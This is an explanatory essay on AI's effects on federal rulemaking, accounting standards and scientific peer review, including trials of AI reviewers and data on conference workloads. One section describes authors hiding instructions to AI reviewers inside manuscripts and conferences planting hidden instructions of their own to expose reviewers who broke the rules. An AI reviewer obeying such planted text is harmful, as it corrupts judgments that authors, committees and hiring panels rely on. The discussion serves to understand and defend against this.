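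In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the legal text seemed to be missing. Staff worried that mistakes could cause lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer experts to catch errors.

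One employee said that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. No one appears to have publicly identified a finished rule that Gemini drafted. The uses reported since then are more modest. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported in August that the department was using AI agents to sort public comments and detect whether they were favourable. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a policy in July that calls for more oversight of higher-impact AI uses and a public inventory of them. The Treasury has also reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents and find regulations to repeal, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

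The U.S. Department of Transportation has made some of its rules slower to issue. Its *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a final rule published in April, requires an additional public notice for any rule that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year or eliminate at least 75,000 jobs over five years. This notice can come before or after the main proposal and gives people another chance to comment.

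The history of that rule also shows that a 20-minute draft might save little time. The department proposed the rule on 16 May 2025, took comments for a month and received only 18, most of them supportive. It published the final version more than ten months after the comment deadline. The published record does not show how much of that time went into writing and how much into legal review, approval or waiting. But the proposal revived an earlier set of procedures, so most of the text already existed when the department began.

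Courts are another obstacle. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to give reasons for their rules, and a court can overturn a rule if the evidence does not support it. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, warns that judges may struggle to review a decision if nobody can explain how an AI system reached it.

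This objection may be too broad. Judges can't see inside an official's head either, and normally review the evidence and the reasons the agency gives. An official who understood an AI draft, checked its evidence and adopted its reasons would be in a fairly strong position. The risk is much greater if the system discards comments before anyone reads them, or writes a justification for a decision officials made for other reasons. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights fears that comments will be discarded unread, and says officials could tell a system to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender.

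The same law would make it harder for the SEC to take over from the FASB. The Act applies only to government agencies, so companies can't use it to challenge standards set by the FASB, which is a private body. If the SEC issued the standards as its own rules, it would have to answer significant comments and be ready to defend each standard in court. AI drafting would therefore face closer legal scrutiny at the SEC than at the FASB.

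Schwarcz says that governments delegate standard-setting to private bodies for expertise and for independence from politics. If the SEC set accounting standards itself, a capable AI system could supply much of the expertise, but it could not make the agency independent of the president who appoints its commissioners or the Congress that sets its budget. The SEC has at most five commissioners, and like the members of a standards board, they decide by majority vote.

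## What automated research does to journals and review committees

The IASB's latest consultation on its own procedures drew 39 letters. The machine learning conference ICLR received about 60,000 papers for its 2027 meeting, more than in all its earlier years combined, according to an October post by Hiemstra (2026). Volunteers have to judge these papers, and an agent can now write one for about $9.

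### Checking, choosing and giving credit

The organizers of ICLR explained what they think peer review is for when they announced their rules for 2027. Reviewers pick out the findings that deserve wide attention, and their criticism pushes authors to make the work sounder. An acceptance also shows people outside the field that the research is credible, and universities and funders use it to decide who gets jobs and money. For this, reviewers have to judge whether a paper is correct and significant. The organizers consider correctness mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work, and they consider significance entirely subjective.

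Grant panels have less to go on, only the proposal and the applicant's record, because the research has not happened yet. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that good writing no longer distinguishes strong proposals from weak ones, since an agent can tailor an application to the funder's criteria and its recent winners. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Applicants can't easily have an agent do the interview for them, but interviews cost more, and panels that rely on past achievements favour established researchers.

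When papers become cheap, expert attention becomes scarcer. If four reviewers spend three hours each on a $9 paper, it uses up 12 hours of their time. An acceptance also becomes a weaker sign of quality, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose they accept 60% of good papers and 15% of weak ones:

| Good papers submitted | Weak papers submitted | Good papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are good |
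|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 600 | 1,350 | 31% |

In the second case, a hiring committee that took an acceptance as proof of good work would be wrong more often than right. The conference could accept fewer papers, but two experiments at NeurIPS suggest this would make its choices more arbitrary.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Authors answered each set of reviews separately. The chairs in 2021 repeated the experiment on a larger scale and did not tell the committees which papers had a double. The results come from Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*:

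| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Without the withdrawn papers, the rate of split decisions in 2021 was 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014. NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold in between, so growth alone does not seem to have made its decisions less consistent. They were never very consistent, though. If both committees in 2021 had accepted 22.7% of the papers at random, they would have split on

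2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%

of them. The committees also had to choose the best papers for talks and special attention. One chose 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the reviewers' scores, which they split into three parts:

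score = f + b + ε

Here f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper (variance 1.28), b is how generous this reviewer is in general (0.24), and ε is this reviewer's own opinion of the paper (1.27). After the chairs corrected for generosity, personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation (1.27/2.55).

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked the papers' citations. Higher scores did not go with significantly more citations among the 414 accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at recognizing poor papers but bad at recognizing good ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to find.

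They also warn against aiming for consistency alone. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but choose badly. When reviewers differ, an author whose good paper is rejected by one committee can submit it to another, but if every conference used the same AI reviewer, the paper might be rejected everywhere.

### More papers than reviewers can read

Submissions have grown quickly at all the large AI conferences. The first three rows below come from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025), *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026).

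| Conference | Earlier submissions | Recent submissions |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) |
| AAAI | about 15,000 (2025) | more than 30,000 (2026) |
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | about 60,000 (2027) |

The two ICLR figures may not be fully comparable, because the 2026 total excludes papers in the wrong format. For the 2026 meeting, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026). At the same workload per reviewer, 60,000 papers would need about 55,000 reviewers.

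Much of the growth in submissions began before AI could do useful research. But ICLR's organizers say that people can now generate something that looks like a paper without being able to verify its main claims. For 2027 they limited each author to 20 submissions, and to one submission with no author qualified to review for the conference. In 2026 about 20% of submissions had no such author. Those that reached full review succeeded about half as often as papers with an author on the committee, though some were excellent. Submissions roughly tripled despite the limits. The cap of 20 could not have prevented much of the increase, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it the year before.

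Software can help with some of the checking. ICLR used it in 2026 to look for references to works that don't exist, but it raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title. ICLR therefore had at least three people examine a flagged paper before rejecting it. Many reviewers had meanwhile let AI write their reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the detection company Pangram classified 21% of the reviews for the same conference as fully AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and ICLR did not punish reviewers based on a detector's result alone.

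### Trials of AI reviewers

AAAI tested an official AI reviewer at its 2026 conference. The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps. It could run code and search the web, and it criticized its own draft review before finishing. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. Every paper also had at least two human reviews, and the AI gave no score or recommendation.

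Biswas and colleagues then collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they had not considered. They rated the AI reviews worse on three of the nine criteria: the reviews focused more on minor issues, contained more technical errors, and gave slightly more bad advice. Respondents had volunteered and knew which reviews came from AI, so the averages may not represent everyone. Among committee members, 49% thought the AI review had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The trial did not test whether AI could choose the papers.

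In 2026, ICML randomly assigned some of its reviewers and papers to one of two rules on language models. One banned them entirely. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Acceptance rates under the two rules were almost identical, at 27.0% and 26.5%. But in a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted a prohibited use. The experiment therefore measures the effect of announcing a rule better than the effect of using AI. Similar acceptance rates could also hide differences in which papers were accepted.

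The most direct comparison of AI and human reviews favours AI by a wide margin. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to write detailed reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and GPT-5.5 compared the two sets of reviews. Former journal editors also judged a sample without knowing which reviews were AI-written. The AI reviews were judged better on every criterion, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. But the service asks reviewers to help authors revise, not to decide what a journal should publish, and King and Worthington did not measure whether the advice improved the papers.

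Opus 4.8 also wrote the two papers that David Africa and Viet Nguyen rejected, although the agents' own reviewer had raised many of the same objections. A model can apparently critique research very well and still design poor studies.

Deciding which papers to accept is a harder test for AI reviewers, partly because their standards change with each new version, so a paper's acceptance could depend on when the conference updated its software. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models judge submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference had made its decisions. The share of papers the model would accept fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. In another comparison, Guo told two versions of Opus that the conference accepts 30% of papers, and their acceptance rates still differed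 by 79 points.

Ranking the papers may work better than accepting or rejecting each one. If a new model scores every paper lower by the same amount, the order stays the same. Guo asked three models to estimate where each paper ranked among the submissions, and their estimates agreed with two human reviewers somewhat better than a third reviewer did. The difference was too uncertain to show that the models were better, but they may be about as good as a human reviewer.

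Tests on old papers can make AI reviewers look better than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it flagged as familiar, whereas Guo would have expected it to accept five. Even without an update, a model can also give the same paper different scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent model gave identical scores in ten runs on only 56.5% of papers. This is a strict test, since a model that independently gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would give identical scores on only about 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57).

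### How authors can game an AI reviewer

The crudest trick is to hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a manuscript. Conferences can search for such text. In 2026, ICML also planted hidden instructions of its own, which exposed several hundred reviews by people who had given papers to a language model against the rules.

Changes to the visible text are harder to police, because a conference can't ban clear presentation. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that authors could raise AI reviewers' scores well beyond their normal variation by changing only how a paper presented its research. An author with access to the conference's model can also keep revising until the score stops rising, much as an agent does with any fixed score. Requiring code and logs would make such revision less rewarding, because reviewers could use them to check the paper's claims.

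The same loop can improve research if the criticism is a request for evidence. Google has offered authors at several conferences a tool that comments on drafts before they submit them. ICLR (2026) reports that in a survey of ICML authors, 31% of respondents with experimental results said they had run new experiments because of the tool's feedback. ICLR offered the tool to its own authors in September and does not show the comments to reviewers.

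### Two forecasts for accounting research

Accounting journals receive far fewer papers than these conferences, but AI will change them too, according to two studies from 2025. In *Accounting Research in the Age of AI*, Keloharju and Keloharju (2025) combined economic theory with interviews of senior journal editors and heads of doctoral programmes. They think people can keep an advantage over AI in higher-order reasoning and in control over access to data. A study of stock returns that applies standard methods to a public database relies on neither. Studying how managers set internal budgets may require both, because a company has to let the researcher in and someone has to interpret what the managers do.

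Novy-Marx and Velikov's mass-produced finance papers, which applied standard tests to widely available data, support the first part of this forecast. Control over data is a less certain advantage because it belongs to whoever holds the data. A company that now lets a professor study its budgets could give them to its own agent instead. The professor would then need to offer something else, such as independence from the company.

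Keloharju and Keloharju also expect slow reviewing to make results obsolete before journals publish them. The wait for a first decision may be only a small part of that delay. This wait averaged 63 days in 2024 at Accounting Horizons, an American Accounting Association journal. Stratopoulos and Wang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Accounting Research*, put accounting's whole publication cycle at two to five years. If an AI reviewer cut the first decision from 63 days to one, a two-year process would shorten by only about 8%. Repeated revisions probably take much longer, and Accounting Horizons allows authors six months for each.

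Stratopoulos and Wang compare people and agents task by task. They limit their forecast to four or five years and did not expect agents to do research with minimal supervision in the near term. FARS began its public run about three months later, and reviewers scored its papers well below acceptance on average, so agents became independent sooner than Stratopoulos and Wang expected, but not yet good. Later evidence supports some of their other judgments more than others:

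| Task | Stratopoulos and Wang's view in 2025 | What agents did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the literature | AI scans widely, people evaluate | Africa and Nguyen praised the agents' searches, but Nguyen thought one agent had largely repeated a published method |
| Finding ideas | AI recombines existing ideas, people supply the original ones | TasteVal's models invented no new components, but neither did its experts |
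| Choosing statistical tests | People decide, AI writes the code | Agents that chose their own tests often accepted chance patterns, and a one-sentence instruction almost stopped this |
| Interpreting results | People are essential | GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty settings for a finding about other models |

The statistical row is the weakest support for a lasting human advantage because the remedy was simple. But the remedy also made two of the three models miss nearly all the real effects, so someone still had to decide which kind of mistake was worse.

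Both studies expect people to keep the work that needs judgment. Stratopoulos and Wang add that independent researchers have an advantage however capable the agents become, because they have reason to publish a study of how auditing software fails and a company that sells it has little. Keloharju and Keloharju are more worried about institutions, which they call "remarkably unprepared". Their main analysis assumes that AI will progress gradually enough for people to adapt.

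### Checking a proof and weighing evidence

Google DeepMind argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive. One of its examples is Co-Scientist, an agent that proposes hypotheses. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Co-Scientist suggested five explanations within two days, and its top suggestion matched the team's unpublished result. But Penadés could recognize the right answer only because his laboratory had already worked it out.

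In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. These are too few drugs to show whether Peltz or Co-Scientist chooses better, and even a good list has to be tested on cells. Google DeepMind wants governments to open up public laboratories and build automated ones. It has a commercial interest in scientists using its agents, but its examples support the argument that laboratory time limits what the agents can achieve.

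Mathematics has a way around this bottleneck. A researcher or an agent can write a proof in Lean, a formal language, and a program then checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as stated is true, whoever wrote it. People still need to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended and decide whether the theorem is interesting. Google DeepMind's Thang Luong fears "proof indigestion", with results arriving faster than mathematicians can absorb them. Automatic checking can increase the demand for people who can judge significance.

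Accounting research has no equivalent of Lean for its main claims. Suppose a paper says that a new disclosure rule made borrowing cheaper. Companies under the rule paid 6.0% interest before it and 5.5% afterwards, while similar companies outside it went from 6.0% to 5.7%. The estimated effect is

(5.5 − 6.0) − (5.7 − 6.0) = −0.2 percentage points

A program can check the subtraction, the data and the code, but it can't observe what the first group would have paid without the rule. Lenders may already have been gaining confidence in those companies for another reason. An agent could check whether the amounts the two groups paid had moved together in earlier years. If they had, the claim would be more plausible but still unproven, and two careful reviewers could disagree about how plausible.

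Nobody can rerun the same year without an accounting rule, so more laboratories would not help. A standards board could create better evidence by introducing a rule in stages, starting with companies chosen at random. This would give researchers a fair comparison group, though companies might object to following different rules from their competitors.

### Training people to judge research

Doctoral students traditionally learned by collecting data, writing code and summarizing the literature for senior researchers. Agents now do much of this. Stratopoulos and Wang suggest that students instead repeat published accounting studies with AI tools. This is sensible because students can compare the agent's answer with a known result and investigate any difference. Google DeepMind also sees a case for working without agents at times, for the same reason that mathematics students still prove theorems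 unaided.

Reviewing is another part of this training. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students and other early-career researchers write many of the reviews, nearly always without pay, so they have good reason to want help. But ICLR's organizers say beginners may not recognize common mistakes in an experiment, and reading other people's flawed papers is one way to learn. A conference could ask new reviewers to write their own assessment before they see the AI's, which would give them the same practice but save them little time.

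Students also need to know which skills will earn them a job. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student in mathematics, wants employers to state in their current job listings which activities they expect to remain valuable, and to hire accordingly. Keloharju and Keloharju propose that accounting programmes select and train students for higher-order reasoning and access to data. A student who starts a doctorate now will probably finish around 2031, after the period that Stratopoulos and Wang were willing to predict.
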